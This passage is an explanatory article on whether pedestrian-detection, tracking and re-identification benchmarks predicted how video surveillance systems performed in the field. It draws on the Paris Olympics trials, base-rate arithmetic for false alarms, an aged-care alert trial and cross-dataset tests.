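# Did computer vision benchmarks predict how surveillance systems perform in the field?

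## What the benchmarks measured and what deployed surveillance systems do

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video. Surveillance was an obvious use for it, because camera networks have long had more cameras than their staff can watch. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of a committee set up under French law to assess automated video analysis around the 2024 Olympics. British control rooms had a similar shortage of staff twenty years earlier. In *How close are we to solving the problem of automated visual surveillance?*, Dee and Velastin (2007) estimated that in a typical installation with 100 cameras and three operators, as few as 3% of the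 screens were being actively watched. Operators also get bored, because most of the time nothing happens on the screens.

Since the mid-2000s, computer vision researchers have measured progress and ranked competing methods on public benchmarks, each a fixed dataset with a scoring rule. Over the same period, police forces, railways and cities installed surveillance systems built from those methods. Field performance is how well such a system works on the operator's own cameras, in ordinary use by the operator's staff. A system is ready when it does a stated job in the field at an error rate and workload that its users accept. Benchmark scores overstate readiness if field results are worse than the scores suggested, and understate it if they are better.

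### From the camera to the patrol

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, tested automatic alarms during the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The Comité d'évaluation describes the process in enough detail to trace a single alarm through it, such as one raised when a passenger climbs down onto the track.

RATP's cameras have a fixed focal length and hang at most 2.7 metres up, at an angle that depends on the layout of the station and the needs of maintenance crews. The video then travels over a network to a server. Some of the Paris police's cameras sent their video over 4G, which can be too slow to deliver enough frames per second for the software to work properly.

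Server software of this kind usually works in layers, each feeding the next, as Dee and Velastin describe. A detector looks for people in each frame, draws a box around each one and attaches a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame so that each person keeps one identity, which researchers call multi-object tracking. The next step depends on the task. Following someone from one camera to another requires re-identification, or re-ID, which compares the person's overall appearance, without using the face as such, with a gallery of stored images from other cameras. A simple rule, "person in forbidden zone", is enough to detect the passenger on the track. Technicians draw the zone as a polygon on each camera's picture. They have to draw it carefully because the head and chest of someone standing safely on the platform can overlap the rails in a flat image.

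The system raises an alarm when its confidence passes the operating threshold. In Paris, the alarm showed the type of event and the camera but didn't mark what had triggered it in the picture. An operator in a separate room looked at the video, checked neighbouring cameras for another angle, and called the security control room if the danger seemed real. The control room decided whether to send anyone.

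| Stage | What it produces | Benchmark family that scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | Video frames | None; the benchmark supplies finished recordings |
| Detector | Boxes around people, with confidence scores | Pedestrian detection |
| Tracker | One path per person | Multi-object tracking |
| Re-identification | A ranked list of images from other cameras | Re-ID |
| Rule ("person in forbidden zone") | An event | None of the three |
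| Operating threshold | An alarm, or no alarm | Only indirectly |
| Operator, control room, patrol | A decision and a response | None |

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) describes how the main pedestrian benchmarks average a detector's miss rate (the share of real pedestrians it fails to report) over a range of false positives per image (FPPI), from one false detection in a hundred images to one in every image. Averaging makes comparisons between detectors fair, but it means researchers don't have to choose a single threshold and accept the errors it produces, as every operator must. Re-ID benchmarks mostly score the order of a ranked list, which doesn't require a threshold.

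Dee and Velastin objected in 2007 that many published systems performed one small part of the surveillance task, often without reference to where they might be used. Real installations consisted largely of pan-tilt-zoom cameras, probably several years old, while many algorithms assumed a fixed camera, high resolution and good light. Even with fixed cameras, spiders built webs over the lens and cleaners knocked the housing.

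### Three families of benchmarks

Pedestrian detection benchmarks came first, and the standard ones contain no surveillance footage, though surveillance researchers cite them as readily as anyone. Dalal and Triggs introduced INRIA in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) because their new method separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing test set. INRIA was harder, with more than 1,800 annotated images of people, taken from hand-picked photographs. For the Caltech dataset (2009), described in *Pedestrian Detection* by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, a driver took a camera through Hollywood, Santa Monica and other busy parts of Los Angeles for about ten hours. The researchers chose the lens and resolution to match what a car maker would use, and annotators drew 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 different pedestrians. The CityPersons images (2017)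 also came from a moving vehicle. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, by Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), describes CityPersons as 5,000 images taken in daylight and dry weather in 27 cities, nearly all of them German.

Tracking benchmarks were closer to surveillance from the start. PETS, a series of workshops with shared video, dealt mainly with surveillance, and its 2009 edition had separate parts for counting people, tracking them and recognising events. But Leal-Taixé, Milan and colleagues (2015) complained in *MOTChallenge 2015* that researchers used different subsets of the data, training methods and scoring scripts, which made published results hard to compare. They created MOTChallenge in response. Its first release, MOT15, appeared in October 2014 with 22 video sequences, half for training and half for testing. The sequences total 996 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

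Later releases were harder. MOT16 had 14 sequences with denser crowds, MOT17 improved the labels on the same material, and MOT20 had up to 246 pedestrians in one frame. In *MOTChallenge*, Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues (2020) regarded surveillance video as a narrow case, with its low frame rate, fixed viewpoint and sparse pedestrians, and also wanted footage from moving cameras and varied angles. That is a sensible aim for general tracking research, but it means that a higher score on the newer sets does not necessarily mean a tracker will work better on footage from a railway's cameras.

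Re-ID has the most datasets, and many are small. VIPeR, from 2007, has 632 people, each photographed once by each of two cameras. Market-1501, from 2015, has 1,501 people and six cameras on a campus, plus half a million distractor images in the gallery. The DukeMTMC video came from eight fixed cameras at Duke University, and two groups turned it into re-ID datasets in 2017. MSMT17, from 2018, has 4,101 people and 15 cameras, also on a campus. *DukeMTMC4ReID*, by Gou, Karanam and colleagues, lists 21 re-ID datasets, of which 11 come from a campus and four from an airport or an underground railway.

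One of those four, *A Systematic Evaluation and Benchmark for Person Re-Identification* (Karanam, Gou and colleagues, 2016), includes conditions that the others leave out. It used video from six cameras beyond the security checkpoint of a mid-sized airport, with people cut out by an automatic detector and tracker. Most academic datasets at that time used hand-drawn boxes neatly centred on a person. An automatic detector can also cut out half a person or a pillar, and the matching software has to handle those errors. The airport's cameras also pointed down at a steep angle, while most academic ones pointed straight ahead.

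The best-known benchmarks all have a leaderboard. The organisers of MOTChallenge publish training videos with the correct answers and test videos without them. Research groups run their trackers on the test videos and upload the output, and a central server scores it against the hidden answers and posts the results in a public table. The organisers of Caltech at first withheld the test videos as well and asked researchers to send in finished detectors. Both arrangements make it harder to tune a method to the test. MOT17 also supplies three sets of ready-made detections that every tracker has to run on, so a tracker can't score higher just because it was paired with a better detector. A method's place in the table therefore shows how it compared with other methods on the same footage under the same scoring rule, which is what matters for research.

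### The vocabulary of errors

Suppose passengers leave ten bags unattended in a station in one day. A system raises 20 alarms, eight of them for real abandoned bags, each a different one. Its recall is the share of real targets that it reports, 8 out of 10, or 80%; the miss rate is the remaining 20%. Its precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 8 out of 20, or 40%. In general, with TP for correct alarms, FP for false ones and FN for misses:

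precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Now the operator raises the threshold, and the system gives only eight alarms, six of them correct. Precision rises to 75% and recall falls to 60%. The software has not improved. The higher threshold has reduced false alarms but increased misses, so quoting only one of the two figures hides the tradeoff.

The base rate is how often the event a system is meant to detect occurs in front of its cameras. At a quieter station, with one abandoned bag a day instead of ten, the system at its original setting might still produce 12 false alarms a day and find 80% of the bags. It would then average 0.8 correct alarms out of 12.8, a precision of about 6%. Benchmarks usually contain far more of these events than a real camera records, and the share of a day's alarms that are correct depends largely on the base rate.

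An alarm can be correct and still give the operator no reason to act, as when software configured to detect people on the track reports a maintenance worker. The Comité d'évaluation therefore separates technical false alarms from operational ones. An alarm is operationally relevant if it is both correct and worth an operator's action.

Domain shift is a difference between the training footage and the footage the system later processes. Before the Paris Olympics, technicians adjusted the software in fine weather. Heavy rain later forced operators to temporarily switch off the analysis on some cameras. Researchers approximate the problem with a cross-dataset test, in which they train a detector on one dataset alone and score it on another.

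In re-ID, a closed set is one in which the person sought is certain to be in the gallery, as in VIPeR, where every query image has a match. In an open set, the person may be absent. Police searching a station's video for a suspect do not know whether the suspect was ever there, and if not, a system that only ranks images will still put a stranger at the top of the list. Adding bystanders to the gallery, as Market-1501 does, makes the search harder but leaves the set closed, because the person sought is still there.

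### What it means for a benchmark to predict

People can mean different things when they say a benchmark "predicts" field performance, and a benchmark may predict it in one sense but not in another.

Predicting field performance may mean predicting the error rate itself, so that a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in the test also misses about 20% on a station's cameras. In France, five competing products went through two rounds of tests before the state signed contracts, using images that the interior ministry had prepared for the purpose. The Comité d'évaluation reports that results in the real environment generally differed from those in the laboratory, partly because of where the cameras were placed. The same algorithm gave fewer false alarms when the camera was closer.

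A benchmark that misjudges how well systems perform in the field could still show which tasks are harder, and so which to attempt first. In 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored systems directly on detecting 37 activities performed by actors at a training site. Godil, Lee and colleagues report in *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* that a person abandoning a package was among the hardest activities to detect. Systems used in France also had trouble with abandoned objects, but were broadly successful at detecting people entering forbidden zones. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the NIST test didn't include entry into forbidden zones, so only one of the two French results can be compared with it.

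The ranking of detectors can also change when the pictures stay the same and only the scoring method changes. Early researchers scored pedestrian detectors on small cropped windows, each with a person in the centre or no person at all, and assumed that the detectors that classified windows best would also perform best on whole photographs. When Dollár and colleagues ran the detectors on the full INRIA photographs, the ranking changed. Two of the detectors had learned to exploit the edges of the cropped windows. A ranking that changes with the scoring method may also change with the camera, so a buyer shouldn't assume that it will hold.

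Predicting field performance can also mean forecasting when software will be usable for a task. People readily make such forecasts when benchmark scores rise every year, and planners and legislators tend to care about them most. Prediction in this sense also depends more than the other meanings on things outside the benchmark. The Paris trials needed software that worked tolerably, but they also needed the French law of 19 May 2023, which authorised such real-time analysis as an experiment.

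### Why the field record is thin

All three meanings need to be checked against field results, which operators seldom publish. The French figures exist because parliament required an evaluation by law. Even so, each operator devised its own indicators, and nearly all the trials used the product of one company, Wintics. A report of the French Sénat concluded that the experiment had not really shown whether algorithmic video surveillance is worth using.

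Vendors choose which results to release, so a company can publicise its best trial and withhold the others, and outsiders cannot tell how many it withheld. A precision figure from a brochure supports almost no conclusion without the number of cameras, the threshold and the base rate.

The worst gap in the evidence concerns missed events. Operators learn of false alarms because somebody has to deal with them, but counting misses requires people to watch the same video as the software and note what it failed to report. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked operators to do this for at least a sample, but only some did, and only occasionally. At one Olympic site, Vaires-sur-Marne, the system had spotted two police patrols inside the watched zone, and nobody had checked whether it had missed others. After the committee asked, the police looked into it and found that there had been only two.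 That was easy to check, but elsewhere the published results can be almost impossible to interpret. RATP set its crowd-movement alarm to respond only to high speeds and recorded no such alarm during the Olympics, which could mean either that there were no crowd surges or that the system missed them all.

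## Converting a benchmark score into alarms per day

Alarm system operators need to know how many alarms each camera will raise per day, what share will be worth acting on, and how many events the system will miss. Papers on pedestrian detection usually give a single percentage. Operators can calculate most of what they need from it, but they also need a few numbers that papers often leave out.

### The log-average miss rate

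A detector's miss rate and false positives per image (FPPI) change with the operating threshold, so researchers measure both at many thresholds and plot one against the other.

A detection normally counts as correct if the area shared by its box and the hand-drawn box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

The log-average miss rate (LAMR), which TU Delft uses for its EuroCity Persons benchmark, reduces the curve to one number. Researchers read off the miss rate at nine FPPI values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and take the geometric mean:

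LAMR = exp[ (ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9 ]

The curves are fairly straight over this range when plotted on logarithmic axes, so the geometric mean of each curve is close to its value in the middle of the range. A LAMR of 20% therefore means roughly that the detector misses 20% of pedestrians when it makes one false detection in every ten images.

Averaging removes the slope of the curve. Suppose one detector misses 40% of pedestrians at 0.01 FPPI, 20% at 0.1 and 10% at 1, while another misses 80%, 20% and 5%. Both score 20%, but an operator who can tolerate only 0.01 FPPI would miss 40% of pedestrians with the first detector and 80% with the second.

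Surveillance researchers have used the metric unchanged. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) applies the same nine points and subtracts the result from one to get an "accuracy". A LAMR of 20% becomes an accuracy of 80%, which a buyer could easily misread as meaning that four out of five alarms are correct.

### From images to days

At one frame per second, a camera yields 86,400 frames a day. Multiplying by FPPI gives the number of false detections before any filtering.

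| FPPI | False detections per camera per day | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,400 | second |
| 0.1 | 8,640 | 10 seconds |
| 0.01 | 864 | 100 seconds |
| 0.0001 | about 9 | 2.8 hours |

One frame per second is slow for surveillance software, but it matches the Caltech benchmark, where researchers score every 30th frame of video recorded at 30 frames per second. Software that analyses ten frames a second produces ten times as many false detections at the same FPPI.

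*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false positives per image (FPPI) as "a reasonable working condition for a real-world system". At that rate, an installation with 100 cameras, each processing one frame per second, would produce 864,000 false detections a day.

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) examined Checkerboards, one of the best detectors of its time, with a LAMR of 18.5% on Caltech. At 0.1 FPPI, Checkerboards made 402 false detections and missed 148 pedestrians in 4,024 test frames. Those frames cover about 67 minutes of driving, so it made about six false detections a minute.

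Detectors nevertheless improved greatly on the benchmarks. In *Fast Feature Pyramids for Object Detection*, Dollár, Appel and colleagues compared detectors on INRIA at the threshold where each found 80% of the pedestrians. The Viola-Jones detector, from the early 2000s, made more than 10 false detections per image, Dalal and Triggs's made about one, and later methods made well under 0.1. At one image per second, that is a fall from over 864,000 false detections per camera per day to fewer than 8,640, although the raw output could still include thousands a day.

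Zhang and colleagues also proposed extending the scored range down to 0.0001 FPPI, because the usual range hardly reflects improvements in how precisely a detector places its boxes. They expected the extended version to matter more as detectors improved. It would also suit surveillance better, since 0.0001 FPPI means nine false detections a day, which an operator could tolerate.

### What filtering removes, and what it costs

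Operators are not sent raw detections. The same error often repeats from frame to frame, and a tracker can join a hundred detections of one lamp post into a single false track. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the 402 false detections by cause, the most common were background objects, mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. A car passes such an object within seconds, but a fixed camera may have it in view all day, so one lamp post could account for thousands of errors. A technician can remove these by masking that part of the picture. The daily figures above are averages, and individual cameras will probably differ greatly from them.

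Some errors that a benchmark penalises would also do no harm in the field. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) divides false positives into boxes of the wrong size on a real person, boxes that lie near a person but don't fit, and "ghost detections" that have nothing to do with any pedestrian. It proposes counting ghosts separately because in automated driving, its subject, a ghost might make a car brake unnecessarily. The distinction also suits an alarm for people on railway tracks, where a second box on a trespasser doesn't matter because someone is there, but a ghost makes an operator check an empty track.

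A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several detections in a row. If false detections occurred at random, with a 10% chance in each frame, requiring three in a row would cut false alarms from 8,640 a day to about 86. The actual reduction is smaller because whatever caused a false detection is usually still there in the next frame.

The rule also misses real people. Pedestrians in the Caltech video stay in view for five seconds on average, according to Dollár and colleagues, so a detector running at one frame per second would see a typical pedestrian in five frames. Suppose it detects the person in 80% of frames, independently each time. It would almost never miss all five, but 28% of the time it would fail to get the three detections in a row that the rule requires. The rule would also delay the alarm by at least two seconds, which is trivial for an abandoned bag but could be serious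 for someone on the track. Analysing more frames per second shortens the delay, but neighbouring frames then look more alike, so requiring several detections in a row filters out fewer false alarms.

If false detections are spread evenly over the picture and the forbidden zone covers a tenth of it, ignoring detections outside the zone removes nine in ten false ones. But if the zone is badly drawn, this also excludes people whose boxes fall just outside it. Raising the threshold also reduces false detections but increases misses, by an amount that depends on the slope of the detector's curve, which the LAMR doesn't show.

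The conversion can also underestimate alarms per day, because FPPI doesn't count correct but operationally irrelevant detections, such as the maintenance worker on the track.

### Why rare events make most alarms false

Pedestrians are common, but most of the events that operators care about are rare, and this changes the arithmetic. Let b be the base rate, the share of observations in which the event occurs. Let r be the recall, and let f be the false alarm rate, which is the share of observations without the event that set off an alarm anyway. Out of N observations, bN contain the event and produce rbN correct alarms. The other (1 − b)N produce f(1 − b)N false ones. Dividing correct alarms by all alarms gives the precision:

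precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

When b is tiny, 1 − b is practically one, and the system raises about f / (rb) false alarms for every correct one.

In a hypothetical station with 100 cameras, software checks each camera's picture about every nine seconds, making roughly 1,000,000 observations a day. Passengers abandon ten bags a day, and for simplicity each bag counts as one observation. The system has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

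| System | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Bags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false alarm rate 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Recall raised to 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0 |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1 |

With 100% recall, the system would find the tenth bag, which matters a great deal if that bag contains a bomb, but the operator would still have 1,000 false alarms to check. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than eight hours, a full shift for one person. Cutting false alarms tenfold would reduce this to under an hour, though eleven out of twelve alarms would still be false.

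Summary scores can hide all of this. The original system classifies 99.9% of observations correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time. Precision measured on a benchmark can also mislead, because it depends on how common abandoned bags are in the test set. If one test observation in ten contained an abandoned bag, the same software, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would have a precision of 99%, compared with 0.9% in the station. Matching passers-by against a police watchlist has the same problem, since hardly anyone in the crowd is on the list.

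Security researchers worked this out for computer networks before most of the vision benchmarks existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 events, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If detection fell to 70%, the share would drop only to 58%. But at one false alarm per 1,000 events, about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected people to ignore the alarms by that point.

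Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than by how well it recognises intrusions. Axelsson admitted that the base rates were assumptions, but b would have to be wrong by orders of magnitude to overturn the conclusion. Axelsson also questioned the test data in a large US evaluation, where detectors found far fewer of the attacks that were new to them, yet their false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but had left the ordinary background traffic much the same. A video benchmark could understate false alarm rates in the same way if its test clips come from the same cameras as its training clips.

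### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

The arithmetic assumes that somebody checks every alarm, but in practice people stop doing so. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this usually happens. Designers set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, so most alarms are false and operators trust the system less. They then respond more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

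Between March 2021 and March 2022, two South Australian care facilities trialled a system that used cameras and microphones to detect falls, calls for help and screams. When the software raised an alert, an off-site monitoring centre contacted staff. The health department and the sites had expected about ten false alerts a day, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*, but they got about three times as many. Many came from staff crouching to help a resident. The consultancy PwC wrote in its evaluation, quoted in InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, that the system was detecting movements "it was programmed to detect" but couldn't reliably distinguish them from similar everyday ones.

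By the final months staff could no longer answer every alert, and at least one unanswered alert was for a real fall. Alalouff reports in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms* that the system also missed most actual events, detecting 22% of them in the last three months and under 2% in the second half of 2021. The state's health minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2022) that the equipment stayed on the walls after the evaluation but was no longer in operation.

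About 33 false alerts a day, shared between two sites, were enough to make the response break down. Control-room operators can probably handle more, because they can dismiss some alarms at a glance, whereas care workers have other duties and must often walk to a room to check. But operators can be overloaded too. A SecuritySA columnist recalls in *The consequences of false alerts* a site where the operator had to log every false alarm and spent virtually all his time doing so instead of watching the cameras.

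Hospital research on trust mostly supports such stories, but results for drivers are mixed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same.

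Some evidence even favors accepting more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested warnings in a cockpit task and found that four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, while systems prone to misses hurt performance. This is a good reason not to set a threshold so high that the system rarely raises an alarm. But the station in the example above has 1,000 false alarms for its one miss, so a result obtained at four to one gives little reason to think that its false alarm rate is acceptable.

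### What a benchmark paper has to report

The conversion needs the following figures. Where a paper omits one, there is usually a substitute, though often a worse one.

- The miss rate at a stated FPPI, or preferably the whole curve. If the paper gives only a LAMR, read it as the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI and assume 8,640 raw false detections per camera per day at one frame per second. Don't guess the miss rate at a stricter threshold. Ask the researchers or the vendor for it.
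- The number of frames analysed per second of video. Without it, calculate for one frame per second and multiply by the rate the installed system will use. Tests that count false alarms per hour of video avoid this step.
- Recall and the false alarm rate as separate figures, with the counts behind them. If the paper gives precision p, recall r and the test set's base rate b, the formula above can be turned round: f = rb(1 − p) / [p(1 − b)]. An accuracy figure alone is useless for rare events.
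- The people left out of the score. The usual CityPersons score covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. One detector listed by Feifel and colleagues has a LAMR of 8.7% on that group and 32.6% on people who are more heavily hidden. If a paper doesn't give a separate result for hidden or distant people, assume that a crowded platform will produce more misses than the headline score implies.
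- Results per event as well as per frame, with the persistence rule and the delay it causes. If these are missing, treat the raw count as a warning about workload rather than a forecast, and have the vendor run the complete system, filters included, on a full day of the operator's own video. On a day when staff know that nothing happened, every alarm is false and nobody has to label a frame. To estimate misses, staff can stage the event a few dozen times at different hours.
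- The base rate, which no benchmark can supply for somebody else's station. Incident logs give a first estimate, probably too low because staff don't notice everything. Work out the precision for that figure and again for one ten times higher. If most alarms would be false in both cases, a few more points of recall won't rescue the system.

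## Pedestrian detection: does the score hold on new cameras?

An operator can convert a benchmark miss rate into missed people and alarms per day only if the detector performs the same on the operator's cameras as it did on the benchmark. Often nobody has checked this. Researchers usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and score it on another part, recorded with the same kind of camera in the same kind of place. The next step in judging a score is to test the finished detector, unchanged, on footage from elsewhere. This matters for both intrusion alarms and crowd-density alarms, because both start by finding people.

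Unless stated otherwise, the miss rates below are log-average miss rates for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

### How the Caltech miss rate fell

In 2003 Viola and Jones applied their detector, which looked for simple patterns of light and dark, to pedestrians. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection* (Benenson, Omran and colleagues, 2014) reports that it misses 95% of pedestrians on the Caltech benchmark. Over the next decade researchers designed better features by hand, largely by trial and error. A feature is a measurement of a small patch of the picture, such as its colour or the direction of its edges. Benenson and colleagues credited most of the decade's progress to better features, and reached a miss rate of 22.5% by combining several known improvements. They saw no clear evidence yet that deep networks, which can learn features from examples, were better at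 detecting pedestrians.

That changed within about a year. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2020) dates a sharp drop in miss rates to the arrival of deep detectors such as CompACT-Deep, and describes Caltech as close to saturated. The later figures in the table come from *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (Brazil and Liu, 2018), and *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023).

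| Year of method | Detector | Features | Miss rate, original labels | Miss rate, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Viola-Jones | Hand-designed | 95% | – |
| 2009 | ChnFtrs | Hand-designed | 56.3% | – |
| 2014 | Katamari | Hand-designed | 22.5% | – |
| 2015 | Checkerboards | Hand-designed | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| 2015 | CompACT-Deep | Deep network | – | 9.2% |
| 2017 | Adapted Faster R-CNN | Deep network | 10.3% | 5.8% |
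| 2018 | AR-Ped | Deep network | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| 2023 | LSFM | Deep network | – | 0.87% |

Some of this drop did not come from better software. The 2017 detector scores 10.3% with one set of labels and 5.8% with another, so a chart that switches from the first set to the second exaggerates the progress. LSFM missed 0.87% after training on other datasets, but 3.1% when trained on Caltech alone.

Training data made an even bigger difference in the early years. Benenson and colleagues trained one detector, SquaresChnFtrs, on different datasets and tested it on Caltech. It missed 50.2% of pedestrians when trained on INRIA's photographs and 34.8% when trained on Caltech's own video. Training on Caltech therefore lowered the miss rate by about 15 points, a gain that a buyer with different cameras wouldn't get. Training on KITTI, another driving dataset that looks much like Caltech, gave a miss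 rate of 61.2%, worse than training on INRIA. Benenson and colleagues concluded that Caltech's pedestrians were of "their own kind", and that training on a few varied pedestrians worked better than training on many similar ones.

They did find that the best methods on one dataset were also among the best on others. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele later got the same result when they ranked three detectors on Caltech and CityPersons, but they had retrained each detector for each dataset. Such a stable ranking helps someone choosing a design to train, but it is weaker evidence of which finished product will work best without retraining.

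### What the best detectors of 2015 still got wrong

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2016 count of false detections was the basis for some of the alarm arithmetic, also measured how far detectors were from human performance. They asked experts to mark the pedestrians in Caltech's test frames. The frames came in random order, so the experts, like most detectors, couldn't use motion. They drew a line from the top of each pedestrian's head to the point between the feet, and software turned the line into a box. Two annotators both marked about a tenth of the images, and their results differed by one box.

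At about 95% recall, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the humans. Khan and colleagues give the human miss rate as 0.88%.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted Checkerboards' errors by hand. Besides the background objects already described, they found many localisation errors, where a box overlaps a real person but fits badly. Most were two boxes on one person. Other errors came from faulty annotations, which sometimes left out a real pedestrian but more often failed to mark an area, such as a dense crowd, that the scoring should have ignored.

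When the leading detectors were rescored, removing all localisation errors improved the scores about as much as removing all background errors. The two changes wouldn't help every operator equally, though, because a localisation error such as a second box around the same person is harmless in an intrusion alarm but inflates a crowd count.

Most of the missed pedestrians were small or partly hidden. Small figures in the video also tend to be blurred and badly exposed, but Zhang and colleagues found that the detector missed them because they covered too few pixels, not because of blur or low contrast. This suggests that a closer camera or a longer lens would help more than a sharper picture of the same size. The researchers also suspected that the detector did badly on cyclists and people seen from the side because the training video contained few of them. Most people in that video walk along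 the pavement, parallel to the car, whereas a camera over a station entrance would record a different mix.

The team also relabelled the data. The original annotators had drawn boxes on some frames and let software fill in the boxes on the frames between, but people bob up and down as they walk, so many boxes sat slightly too high or too low. The new annotators labelled each test frame separately and could watch the whole video to decide whether a shape was a person. They relabelled a tenth of the enlarged training set in the same way, and the team used a detector trained on those labels to realign the boxes in the rest.

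Better training labels alone cut the miss rate of RotatedFilters, a faster relative of Checkerboards, from 17.2% to 13.0% on the corrected test set. On the original test set it fell from 19.2% to 16.8%, so the gain didn't come only from matching the new labelling style. Adding a deep network and a step that tightened the boxes brought the miss rate down to 10.0%. The order of the published methods barely changed under the new labels, which suggests the old leaderboard was a sound comparison of methods on Caltech. These results don't show how any of the methods would perform on another camera.

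### Scoring detectors on data they had not seen

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2021), Hasan, Liao and colleagues used a cross-dataset test to compare specialised pedestrian detectors with general-purpose object detectors. They trained both kinds on the same pedestrian images, so the test compared their designs.

The figures below come from the extended version of the study, *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (2022).

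| Detector | Type | Tested on Caltech, trained on Caltech | Tested on Caltech, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | Specialised | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| CSP | Specialised | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet | Specialised | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
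| Cascade R-CNN | General | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

A fair comparison in such a table keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. Otherwise a detector can seem to have transferred well because the new test was easier. After the same CityPersons training, PRNet, another specialised detector, missed 10.8% on CityPersons and 10.7% on Caltech. The specialised detectors in the table that were trained on Caltech miss only 4% to 6% there, so PRNet's nearly equal scores don't show perfect transfer.

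By that measure, BGCNet missed about 4% of Caltech pedestrians when trained on Caltech and about 10% when trained on CityPersons. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose much less, from 6.2% to 8.8%, and it overtook every specialised detector. Detectors trained only on Caltech all did badly on CityPersons, missing between a third and a half of the pedestrians, but both general detectors still beat the specialists.

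A stronger backbone, the large network that turns the image into features, could also explain why some detectors transfer better. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN both used one called HRNet, so the backbone doesn't explain the difference between them. Hasan and colleagues also gave CSP that backbone. With it, CSP beat Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons when both had trained there (9.4% against 11.2%), but Cascade R-CNN did better when both had trained on EuroCity Persons instead (10.9% against 11.5%). The second gap is small, but Cascade R-CNN also won the other comparisons in which both moved from one driving dataset to another, including a clearer one on Caltech (8.1% against 10.4%). When both had trained on crowd photographs from the web, however, CSP did better on CityPersons (11.8% against 15.1%).

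So the Caltech leaderboard overstated how ready specialised detectors were for new footage, and it barely reflected how much general detection had improved. A buyer using it to draw up a shortlist would have dropped Faster R-CNN, which had more than twice BGCNet's miss rate on Caltech but performed about as well on unfamiliar footage.

Still, much of the earlier progress on the benchmark was real. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele ran a similar test with ACF, a detector with hand-designed features, and their adapted Faster R-CNN. With Caltech training, the miss rate on Caltech fell from 27.6% for ACF to 10.3% for Faster R-CNN. With CityPersons training, it fell from 51.3% to 21.2%. Both are reductions of about 60%. The move to deep networks therefore helped roughly as much on new footage as on familiar footage, even though the miss rate itself was about twice as high. (Faster R-CNN also had the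 benefit of earlier training on a large collection of general images.)

Later gains among the specialist detectors carried over less evenly. From ALFNet to BGCNet, the miss rate on Caltech fell by a third when the detectors were trained on Caltech and by 43% when they were trained on CityPersons. When they were trained on Caltech and tested on the harder CityPersons images, it fell by only an eighth.

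### Why specialised detectors transferred badly

Hasan and colleagues blame design choices that fit the benchmark too closely, and give anchors as an example. Anchors are the thousands of preset boxes that Faster R-CNN and similar detectors lay over the picture. The detector decides which ones probably contain an object, then adjusts those to fit. If no anchor is close to the right size, the detector is likely to miss the person or draw a poor box.

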